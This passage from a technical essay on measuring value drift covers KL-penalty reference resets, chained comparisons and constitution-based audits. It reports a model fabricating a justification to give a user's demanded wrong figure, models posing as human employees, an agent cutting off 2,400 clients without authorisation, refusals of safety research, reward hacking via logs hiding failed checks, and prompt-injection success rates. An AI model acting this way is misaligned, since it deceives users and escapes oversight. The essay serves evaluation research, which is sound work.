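where $\ell$ is the score for each possible next token. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the new model, −1 gives the old one and 1 doubles the change between them. The amplified model said more often, and often sooner, that it was in a test. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses the same kind of difference to list the tokens that fine-tuning favours most, which can give clues about what a model has learned.

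None of these comparisons shows what the original model would choose if it could understand an input that is too hard for it. If it misunderstands a technical log, its activations reflect that misunderstanding. Activations can also change between checkpoints because the model's abilities have changed. A later checkpoint may respond more strongly to signs of fraud because it has become better at spotting them, even though its willingness to commit fraud hasn't changed.

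An internal comparison can still help an evaluator decide what to ask. If features related to fraud change sharply on long accounting tasks, the evaluator can write short fraud scenarios that the original model understands and compare the two models' choices in them.

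## What happens when training replaces its reference

Developers already replace outgrown original models, but mostly in training rather than in measuring drift. With the KL penalty described earlier, reinforcement learning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the reward the model loses for each nat of divergence. The reference may also be the anchor.

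A reference reset replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a more recent checkpoint. Evaluators still measure drift from the original model, but training no longer pulls the current model back towards it, so they may find more drift.

### Why an old reference holds a model back

The penalty applies equally to new skills and new values. In the earlier invented example, a 30-token solution that the anchor would almost never have written added 87 nats of divergence. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the penalty for that solution is 0.87, which cancels most of a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The reward is capped, but divergence can keep growing, so the penalty can make up a growing share of the objective as a model improves.

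In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Although $\beta$ was only 0.0001, they observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model then changed less and less with each update.

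They solved this with a "hard reset", copying a recent snapshot of the model into the reference and clearing the optimiser's record of past updates. The divergence from the reference then starts again at zero, so the model can move further before the penalty becomes large. They usually did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

The full recipe had eight consecutive runs. When the researchers extended the first run, scores on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, dropped sharply. When they instead did a hard reset and continued with the same data and settings, validation scores kept improving. This is the clearest evidence in the report that resets help, but it doesn't show whether the new reference or the cleared optimiser caused the improvement.

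The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains can't all be attributed to resets, because later runs also added training data, penalised answers that didn't end properly, sampled more answers per question and allowed longer ones. Some of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

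*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, with $\beta$ at 0.001. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained only by reinforcement learning, ran for 10,400 steps, which means about 25 replacements. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the end, the reference was far more capable than the model that training started from.

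*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training of Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also updates its reference. The method keeps the new model close to the reference indirectly, by fitting the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the reference's to the reward, without a separate penalty.

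Some developers drop the penalty altogether for tasks where a fixed rule determines the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

### How a model can lose its best answers

Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why resets help. It starts from response coverage, which measures how easily a model produces the answers with the highest reward:

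$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of highest-reward answers to prompt $x$. The fraction is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce one of them, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives a best answer half the time on half of its prompts and 1% of the time on the rest (invented figures). It averages 2 attempts on the first group and 100 on the second, so its coverage is 51.

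A strong penalty towards a fixed reference keeps coverage from getting much worse, but it also limits improvement. For any reference, the model that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference gives the best answer a probability of 1%, and every other answer earns 1 point less. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the best answer a probability of only 2.7%. To raise that to 99%, the developer would have to cut $\beta$ to about 0.11. More generally, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward with a fixed reference requires a $\beta$ of roughly $\varepsilon$ or less.

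A penalty that weak also lets the model move in the wrong direction. For example, a model might give a decent answer (reward 0.9) 80% of the time, the best answer (reward 1) 10% of the time and a useless answer (reward 0) 10% of the time. REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO, changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The average is 0.82, so the decent answer's score rises by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and the best answer's by only 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018. After a small step, the average reward has risen but the best answer has become less likely.

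Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Their example has one prompt and a starting coverage of at most 6, so the initial model finds a best answer easily. Before REINFORCE can settle within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, coverage rises to a value exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the model would at some point give a best answer only once in about 22,000 attempts. Training then stalls because the model almost never produces the answer it needs to learn from. The penalty pulls the model strongly towards the original only after most of the damage has happened.

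With resets, a developer can use a strong penalty in every stage. The model improves a little, becomes the new reference and improves a little more. If each stage reaches its optimum, both reward and coverage improve every time. After $t$ stages the model falls short of the highest possible reward by at most

$$\frac{\beta \log \mathcal{C}_0}{t}$$

where $\mathcal{C}_0$ is the original model's coverage. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting coverage of 6, the shortfall after ten stages is at most 0.18.

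Real training doesn't reach each optimum exactly, and the theory allows for only small errors. In the same case, if each stage misses its optimum by no more than about 0.000008 nats, the theorem guarantees that the model keeps at least half of the original's probability of giving a best answer on at least 72% of prompts. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps in the corresponding part of training. Their complete guarantees also cover only a simplified model that learns from fixed features and answers in one turn. The theory therefore plausibly explains why resets work, but doesn't prove that they will work in a large language model.

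"Best" here means only "highest reward". If a judge gives its highest reward to a log that hides a failed check, good coverage makes it easy for the model to find that log.

### What repeated resets do to the original's influence

The same formula shows what resets cost the original. If each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference and reaches its optimum, then

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{i-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

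Substituting each stage into the next gives, after $k$ stages,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single stage with the anchor as reference and a penalty of $\beta/k$ would produce exactly this model. In theory, then, ten resets at the full penalty allow as much drift from the anchor as a single stage at a tenth of the penalty.

The table continues the invented example, in which the anchor assigns an answer a probability of 1%, the answer's reward advantage is 1 and $\beta = 1$. Each stage multiplies the odds of that answer by $e$, or about 2.7.

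| Stages completed | Probability of the answer | Divergence from the previous stage's model | Divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

In the tenth stage the penalty is almost zero, although the model now nearly always gives an answer that the anchor gave once in a hundred attempts. With the anchor as a fixed reference and the same $\beta$, the probability of that answer would have stayed at 2.7%. The arithmetic is the same whether the answer is a correct proof, in which case the resets have removed an obstacle to learning, or an edit that hides a failed check, in which case they have removed a safeguard.

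An answer's rarity in the anchor delays its spread only briefly. An answer the anchor gives once in a million attempts would take 14 stages to pass 50%, compared with five for the 1% answer. Only a probability of exactly zero would never rise, and language models seldom assign one.

The formula is more reassuring about choices that the reward ignores. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the anchor, however many stages follow. Suppose an agent can finish a task with an honest log or a doctored one, the reward depends only on whether the task is finished, and the anchor favors the honest log by 9 to 1. In theory, that ratio never changes. But in a real network, the same weights produce many kinds of answer, so training on one choice can change another. Resetting the reference repeatedly would not correct that error, because each new reference includes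 it.

The derivation assumes that the reward and $\beta$ never change and that every stage reaches its optimum. NVIDIA changed its reward and data between runs, and DeepSeek ended each stage after a fixed 400 steps. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, a stage that reached its optimum would multiply the odds in the example by $e^{1000}$, so DeepSeek's stages almost certainly ended far short of it. The formula gives the direction in which resets push a model, but not how far a particular model will move.

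### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than loosen the tie to the original model, which a developer could also do by reducing the penalty. They used a task where models summarise Reddit posts. They trained the summariser with one reward model and used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. This let them detect reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting mistakes in the reward.

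An experiment on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model compared a penalty of 0.06 towards a fixed reference with a penalty of 0.3 towards a reference reset every 200 steps. According to the derivation, the two should earn similar rewards after about 1,200 steps. The rewards used in training were roughly similar, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets.

None of the fixed penalties the researchers tried worked as well as resetting the reference. They also tested keeping the original model as the reference while lowering the penalty to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$. In theory, this has the same optimum as resetting at every stage. It did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

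Ackermann and colleagues think that resetting the reference leads training to "flatter" solutions, where small changes to the model's weights barely affect the reward. In a Pythia run, the reward model became more accurate on the summariser's output as the solution became flatter, mostly after the reward had stopped rising. Resetting the reference then let training continue from that region, where the reward model was more reliable. Gradually weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't keep the model in that region.

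The benefit was large in most of the summarisation tests but disappeared on a broader set of instructions. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
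| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

When the researchers repeated the whole procedure twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on general instructions, resets did worse in one repeat and better in the other. Resets also need many more training steps. A method that directly encourages flat solutions, without a reference model, beat both approaches at all three sizes on general instructions.

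These experiments measure how well a model summarises or follows instructions, and the NVIDIA and DeepSeek results measure how well it solves problems. A model could improve on all of these measures whether it kept its values or lost some. The nearest evidence on values is Bhatia and colleagues' finding that weakening PPO's penalty allowed larger shifts in stance. Resets also loosen the tie to the original model, so they might allow similar shifts where the reward favours one side.

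If resetting the reference keeps the reward model accurate, the trained model may end up further from the anchor and closer to what people want. To find out how resets affect values, a developer could train two copies of a model to the same task score, one with resets and one with a fixed reference. An evaluator could then compare both copies with the anchor on the shared-competence set.

### Keeping the original as one of several references

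A developer doesn't have to choose between the original and a newer reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives an exact solution for a penalty that is a weighted sum of divergences from several models. The references act together like a single one, whose probabilities come from raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. If the anchor has weight $w$ and the latest checkpoint has the rest, each stage's optimum is

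$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{w}\; \pi_{i-1}(y \mid x)^{1-w}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same form of update to conversations, but replaces the immediate reward with an estimate of an answer's longer-term value.

Keeping even a small weight on the anchor changes the long-run result. With ordinary resets, the answer in the example approaches 100%. With the anchor included, repeated stages settle where $\pi_i$ equals $\pi_{i-1}$, which gives

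$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(w\beta)}$$

This is the optimum of a single stage with a penalty of strength $w\beta$ for moving away from the anchor. In the example, the answer's probability levels off at 6.9% if $w$ is 0.5, at 60% if $w$ is 0.2 and at 99.6% if $w$ is 0.1. The weight determines how far the model can eventually move from the anchor, while the newer reference keeps the change in each stage small. But the limit applies to both useful skills and misconduct, so a large weight brings back the problem that resets were meant to solve.

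When two answers earn the same reward, the anchor also keeps pulling the model back toward the anchor's own odds of giving each one. Suppose the anchor is 9 times as likely to write an honest log as a doctored one, and training on other tasks accidentally reduces that ratio to 2 in the current model. Repeated stages with the anchor would restore the ratio to 9, while ordinary resets would leave it at 2 because their only reference would be the latest checkpoint.

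The same pull does harm where the anchor's answer is undefined. Suppose a technical choice is beyond the anchor's ability, and it picks option A 99% of the time because A is listed first. If the reward doesn't distinguish between the options, repeated training stages pull the later model towards the same 99% rate, even if it had a good reason to prefer B. Training would then preserve a habit as if it were a value. A smaller weight on the pull would slow this down, but the later model would still end up at the same rate.

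The developer could avoid this by varying the weight by prompt, which the formula allows because it applies to each prompt separately. The anchor would get a positive weight on prompts where it passes the comprehension checks and a weight of zero elsewhere. On the harder prompts, it could then influence the model only indirectly, through whatever the model generalises from the easier ones. Experiments would have to show whether a preference for honest logs on short tasks carries over to the eleventh hour of a database migration.

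## Moving to a newer reference while keeping the original

Once the original model can handle too few of the important inputs, evaluators may choose to use a later checkpoint as the reference for measuring drift. Developers face a similar choice with reference resets. Re-anchoring means adopting a new reference, either in place of the original or beside it, and there are three ways to do it.

Suppose the original refuses 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests, checkpoint 5 refuses 90% and checkpoint 10 refuses 86%. An evaluator who replaces the original with checkpoint 5 reports a fall of 4 points at checkpoint 10. An evaluator who links the references in a chain adds the earlier fall of 5 points and reports 9. An evaluator who keeps both references compares checkpoint 10 with each and reports a fall of 4 points since checkpoint 5 and 9 since the original.

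Replacement takes the least work of these, but it leaves out everything that changed before checkpoint 5. The chain and the direct comparison agree here only because every model got the same requests. If the score falls 2 points on 400 inputs in the first link and 6 points on 900 inputs in the second, the chain gives a total fall of 8 points, which isn't the change on either set of inputs.

### How errors build up in a chain

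Suppose a chain has nine links, and the evaluator measures each with an independent standard error of 1.5 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the total is $1.5 \times \sqrt{9} = 4.5$ points. Suppose the judge also slightly favours whichever answer it reads second, and the newer checkpoint's answer always comes second. If this adds 0.5 points to every link, these errors add up to a total bias of $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$ points. The table applies the same invented figures to chains of other lengths.

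| Links | Standard error of the total | Total bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 36 | 9.0 | 18.0 |

Using four times as many inputs per link would halve the standard error but leave the bias unchanged. A direct comparison with the original has only the errors of a single link, no matter how many rounds of training separate the two models.

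The square-root rule applies when the evaluator collects new answers for every link. If the evaluator reuses checkpoint 5's recorded answers to the same questions, any sampling error in them raises one link and lowers the next by the same amount, so it cancels out in the total. But with the same inputs and recorded answers throughout, the evaluator could compare the first and last models directly.

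Changing the mix of inputs between links causes another error, which price index statisticians call chain drift. Suppose a model's refusal rate for fraud requests falls from 90% to 80% in one round and returns to 90% in the next, while its refusal rate for weapons requests never changes. If fraud requests make up half the inputs in the first link and 80% in the second, the overall refusal rate falls by 5 points and then rises by 8. Adding the two changes gives a rise of 3 points, although the model's refusal rates for both kinds of request are the same as at the start.

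Limits on each link don't limit the total drift either, as in the case of the model that lost 2 points a round. With a 3-point limit per link, a model could fall by up to 27 points over nine links without exceeding the limit on any of them. A developer who uses a chain therefore also needs a limit on total drift from the original.

Adding up KL divergences is worse, because KL has no triangle inequality: as the refusal example showed, the sum over the links can be far smaller than the divergence between the two ends. An evaluator can get a valid limit by converting each link first. Pinsker's inequality, a tighter relative of the theorem that linked KL to changes in stance, says that a link with divergence $D$ can change the rate of any behaviour by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Changes in a rate do add up, so for the ten links in that example

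$$|\text{total change}| \le \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sqrt{D_i/2} \approx 0.30$$

The true change was 0.20. For long answers, though, each $D_i$ is so large that this limit becomes useless too.

Models can change a lot from one release to the next. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on truthfulness, fairness and safety. They used 200 fixed questions from each of five benchmarks, with three prompt wordings. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points between neighbouring generations, compared with 2.22 points in a simulation where only chance varied. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse.

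In the published scores, the average change from the first generation to the third is 10.8 points. That is more than the average for one step but less than the 16 points that two steps would give if they always went in the same direction, which they did in 9 of 20 cases. On a toxicity test, Yi's score rose by 9.5 points and then by another 13.0. On a test of social bias, Qwen's rose by 24.3 and then fell by 22.0, so an evaluator using the second generation as the reference would see a large fall, while one using the first would see a small rise.

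These changes don't measure value drift, because the benchmarks partly test ability and the generations also differ in pretraining and sometimes in size. Fan and colleagues limit their claims to small open models and mostly non-standard versions of the benchmarks. Within those limits, the results support their advice to remeasure each new release instead of reusing old scores.

### Handing over to a new reference

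Keeping the original beside a newer reference avoids most of these problems. A developer could introduce the newer one in five steps:

1. Compare the candidate with the original on the overlap set, the inputs on which the evaluator runs both references.
2. Have people judge the candidate on inputs that the original can't handle.
3. Record how far the candidate has already drifted, and which of those changes the developer accepts.
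4. Compare new checkpoints with both references for several rounds.
5. Keep a permanent core of inputs on which every later checkpoint still faces the original.

Finding no clear difference on the overlap set doesn't show that the models agree. Suppose the candidate chooses the safe option 2 points less often than the original on 400 inputs, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 0.8. A developer who will tolerate a fall of up to 3 points can't yet accept this candidate, even though the difference could be chance. If the measured fall stayed at 2 points, the developer would need about 3,000 inputs to bring the whole interval within the limit. The developer should also check each topic separately, because a candidate that has become stricter about fraud and laxer about privacy could have the same average as the original.

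For the harder inputs, it helps if people write down their own choice before they see the candidate's. This makes them less likely to be swayed by a persuasive answer, and their choices can serve as a separate reference later. They will need time and expert help with long tasks. If they see only the last page of a twelve-hour database migration, they will be judging the candidate's summary of its work rather than the work itself.

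The record of accepted drift prevents the handover from resetting the count to zero. If the developer allows 6 points of drift from the original and the candidate has already drifted 2, later checkpoints can move only 4 more points in that direction. The record should identify which changes were improvements and which the developer merely tolerated. Otherwise, a later team may assume somebody approved all of them.

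Running both references for some rounds tests whether the link between them works, which can't be done once the original is gone. Suppose the newer reference scored 2 points below the original at the handover, and a new checkpoint scores 1.5 points below the newer reference on the same inputs. The checkpoint should then be 3.5 points below the original. If a direct comparison gives 5 points instead, and the discrepancy is larger than chance would explain, the link is biased. The evaluator might find that the judge's instructions or the sampling settings had changed.

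The permanent core should consist of inputs the original clearly understands, chosen without looking at which option it prefers. The developer has to keep these inputs out of training. The developer should also store every answer, because an average can't show which choices changed. Some inputs will eventually leak or stop distinguishing between checkpoints. The developer can remove these by a rule set in advance and recalculate earlier results without them.

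Several of these steps have precedents outside AI. Exam boards use test equating to put scores from different exams on one scale. They often repeat some questions from an old exam in a new one, which lets them distinguish a harder exam from a weaker group of students. When statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index, they price the old and new baskets over the same period, then join the two series there. The overlap set and the period with two references apply the same idea to checkpoints. The permanent core resembles the repeated exam questions, except that exam boards usually rotate theirs to limit leaks.

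Three aspects of this procedure are proposals: having people approve the candidate on harder inputs, keeping a running account of accepted drift, and combining all five steps. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on successive checkpoints of a model.

### What the overlap set cannot show

Agreement on the overlap set is weak evidence of the candidate's values on the inputs that made a new reference necessary. For example, two hypothetical candidates could both agree with the original on 98% of the overlap set, but on long technical tasks that the original can't follow, one could report a failed check 95% of the time and the other 60%. A larger overlap set wouldn't distinguish them, because it still wouldn't include those tasks.

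Price indices have a similar limit. An index can track smartphone prices from the month smartphones enter the basket, but linking the old and new baskets doesn't provide a price for 1990, when smartphones didn't exist.

Adopting the second candidate would also make its faults part of the baseline. A later checkpoint that reported failed checks 60% of the time, as the candidate does, would show no drift, while one that improved to 95% would show a large change. On inputs the original can't handle, the evaluator should therefore describe the result as distance from the candidate, not as a measure of how well the checkpoint has kept the original's values. Whether the candidate's behaviour on those inputs is acceptable is a judgement people make in the second step.

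Exam equating doesn't help here because it assumes that both exams test the same skill, and good behaviour on short questions may not carry over to long tasks.

### How developers choose earlier models for comparison

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model, reporting its tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. In recent cards, the comparison models change almost every time:

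| New model | Main comparisons for alignment |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 |

This practice is closest to replacing the reference each time, although Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 link the last two rows. These models are separate products of different sizes, and the aim is to decide whether the newest is safe to release. Recent models are a sensible reference for that decision, but comparing against them doesn't measure how far Claude has moved since an early version.

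In the main audit of Opus 5, an investigator model tried to provoke bad behaviour in about 3,200 sessions per model, and a judge model scored the transcripts. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. So an evaluator who wants to include older models in the comparison has to run them again under the new conditions.

The UK AI Security Institute did this when it tested Opus 5, rerunning four earlier models. Opus 4.7 partially refused to help with AI safety research in 18.1% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 9.4% and Opus 5 in 11.1%. Opus 5's rate was slightly higher than Opus 4.8's, perhaps by chance, and 7 points lower than Opus 4.7's. An evaluator with only one of those references would have seen only one of these differences.

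Old scores can mislead when the test conditions change. For both cards, the company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to hide malicious instructions in 40 coding scenarios. With reasoning on, the attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts in July and 2.68% in September. The rate probably rose because the September tests included safety classifiers that pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5.

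Attacks on Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards, succeeded 9.26% of the time in September. That is about 17 times Opus 5's July rate but only 3.5 times its September rate. Even the smaller gap is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

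The September card also contains something close to an overlap study, with tests taking the place of reference models. Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker, and ran the old and new versions against the same four models with reasoning on:

| Model | Success rate, old attacker | Success rate, new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
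| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

No single conversion factor could link the two columns, because the rate rose 34-fold for Opus 5 and six-fold for Fable 5.1. Opus 5 also went from second best to worst. These figures measure resistance to attack, and they are harder to interpret because of the requests passed to Opus 4.8. They still show that an overlap can reveal when two measures are too different to join in one series.

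#### Criticism of the Opus 4.8 card

A published critique of the Opus 4.8 card questions both the comparisons and the judges. Anthropic did not write a new risk report for Opus 4.8, saying it wasn't more capable than Mythos Preview. The critic argues that this reasoning holds only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable on any relevant task, and the card itself included two biological and chemical tests on which it did better, though Anthropic discounted both results.

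The critic also objects that the previous model, Opus 4.7, helped to assess its successor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles, and a variant of Opus 4.7 helped to run the audit. Models from one family may share blind spots, so they could agree only because they are alike. Anthropic had tested whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, but that test can't detect mistakes that the models share.

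This is a serious problem for measuring drift, because a judge whose values have moved in the same direction as the new model's may miss the drift. Keeping the original as a reference doesn't solve this when a newer model scores both sets of answers, so people or unrelated models also need to check some of the scores. However, shared origin doesn't guarantee favouritism. In the next audit, Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, and it rated Opus 5 as better behaved than itself on most measures.

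Later cards also rely on judgments about earlier models. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low partly because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. Anthropic also rated Sonnet 5's risk as very low, though higher than that of previous Sonnet models. The critique quotes similar wording for Opus 4.8, whose risk was rated very low but higher than that of models before Mythos Preview.

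A rating with broad categories can stay the same through several increases. For Mythos 5.1, the rating changed to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain. These ratings cover ability and safeguards as well as values, so they aren't evidence of value drift. But if Anthropic revises its view of one model, it also has to reconsider every rating that relied on that model.

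According to the September card, the internal audit may miss some problems. It had little coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, and outside evaluators, not Anthropic's own tests, caught the recent incidents. An old reference is also likely to be weakest on long tasks, so adding more old models to the same audit wouldn't make up for the thin coverage.

### Keeping old models runnable

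All of this requires that the original model can still be run. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights of all models it has released publicly or put into significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. An early post-training checkpoint that nobody deployed could fall outside that commitment, yet it may be the best anchor for iterative post-training. A developer should therefore decide to keep it before training continues.

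Storing the original model is a small problem, since 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes. Running it years later is harder, because the evaluator also needs the tokenizer, conversation format, system prompt, tools and sampling settings. Even a changed default can spoil a comparison. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests labelled as having no reasoning had used it, because newer Claude models had reasoning on by default.

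Developers may keep some old models running for a while for commercial reasons. Opus 4.8 still answers requests that the newer models' safeguards block, so Anthropic has a reason to maintain it. Outside researchers have less control over which models stay available, as Stroganov and METR found when developers withdrew models they had tested. A promise to preserve weights doesn't by itself give researchers access to them.

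Open weights make this easier. Fan and colleagues specified the exact version of every model, along with the prompts and settings, so others can repeat the tests. But they kept only totals, not the answer to each question, so anyone who wants to know which answers changed between generations has to run all 12 models again.

The evaluator needs to preserve the judge too. If the developer withdraws it, old scores alone would be of little use, but a new judge can score the original model's stored answers together with the latest checkpoint's, as long as the evaluator kept the full text.

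### Human judgments as a reference

Stored human judgments can replace a model as the reference on some inputs. The evaluator gives a set of cases to a panel, records what each person would choose and why, and compares every checkpoint with those records. Evaluators can keep using the records without running old software. With enough time and help, people can also judge cases that the original model can't understand.

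However, agreement with people does not measure drift. Suppose each case has two options, and the original and a later checkpoint both agree with the panel on 80% of cases. If the two models depart from the panel on different cases, they disagree with each other on 40% of cases despite their identical scores. An evaluator can detect this by storing and comparing both models' answers to every case, but not from the two overall percentages alone.

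The panel's judgments also cover only the cases it saw, and another panel might choose differently. The evaluator should keep each panelist's answers rather than just the majority view. If a case split the panel 51 to 49 and a checkpoint switches sides on it, the checkpoint may have drifted, but it hasn't clearly become worse.

### Written principles as a reference

A text doesn't grow weaker as models improve. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a long document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), by a member of OpenAI's alignment team writing in a personal capacity, describes the Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. The constitution relies more on the model's judgment, which may make it more useful in unfamiliar situations but harder to use as a fixed standard.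 Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that judgment can adapt where fixed rules can't, but that the results are somewhat less predictable and harder for people to evaluate.

One group of researchers tested seven models against the constitution. They divided it into 205 tenets and used Petri, the automated auditing tool described earlier, to pressure the models in conversations of up to 30 turns. Claude models then reviewed the suspicious transcripts and decided which contained real violations.

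| Model | Confirmed violations | Transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 200 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 205 | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 204 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 238 | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 205 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33 | 267 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 207 | 15.0% |

A text can serve as a common reference for models from different companies, including models that predate it. The researchers understood that Anthropic's special training on the constitution began with Opus 4.5. Sonnet's violation rate had already halved by then, so they could not credit that training with the whole improvement. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by only a few violations, and the researchers ran each test once.

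One reader objected that some violations come from a lack of ability, and that the researchers should have scored invented facts separately. This is the capability confound again. But greater ability alone probably doesn't explain the low rates, because GPT-5.2 was also capable and broke Anthropic's principles as often as Sonnet 4 did.

Not every false statement is an honest mistake. In one case, a user asked how much a saver should deposit each month and demanded the answer $154.47. Sonnet 4.6 correctly calculated $132.42, then gave the user's figure and invented a reason for it. The model had already found the right answer, so lack of ability can't explain why it gave the wrong one. An evaluator could separate such cases from honest mistakes by asking the same question without the pressure.

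The choice of test also mattered. A second method searched for single prompts that reliably produced violations of the most important tenets. It found 101 confirmed violations for Sonnet 4.5 and 106 for Sonnet 4.6, so it didn't show the clear improvement seen in the first test. The search concentrates on whatever weakness is easiest to exploit, which means these counts aren't rates. The main weaknesses changed from unnecessary refusals and one-sided political answers in Sonnet 4.5 to invented data in Sonnet 4.6.

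#### Who interprets the text

Deciding what the constitution requires is harder. It tells Claude never to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, but also to lean towards following the instructions of the business that deploys it. When a business told the models to pose as human employees, every Claude model in the test did so. The researchers counted this as a violation, and these cases account for four of Opus 4.6's seven violations. Someone who thought the business's instructions should take priority would count only three, which lowers the rate from 2.9% to 1.3% with no change in the model.

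New abilities create more of these cases. In another simulated test, Opus 4.6 saw unusual activity while monitoring a computer network at night. After about three minutes without a reply from staff, it cut off 2,400 clients to stop what turned out to be a routine backup. Few people would defend that decision, but a principle against drastic action doesn't specify how long an agent should wait, or how much damage it should risk by waiting. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* recommends adding more examples, and making them clearer, to settle difficult cases.

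Those examples could work like case law for measuring drift. People would decide each new kind of case, write down their reasons and apply the decision to every checkpoint, including earlier ones where possible. This proposal would need people who don't simply adopt the latest model's reading of the principles. If each new checkpoint interprets the principles for itself, its reading can drift along with its behaviour, and it will keep judging that behaviour compliant.

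The written principles can change too. GPT-4o had an 11.7% violation rate when the same researchers tested it against the latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, but it had not been trained on that version, so part of that figure may reflect changes in the rules. A developer that revises its principles should keep the old version and score some checkpoints against both, just as it would run two reference models during a handover.

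Scoring against a single text can also miss changes in values that the text barely mentions. *Side Effects of Character Training* describes a way to look for these changes by training several models on different constitutions, then scoring every model against every constitution. Most of the models acquired the intended values, but with side effects on other values. Scoring each model only against its own constitution would have missed those side effects.
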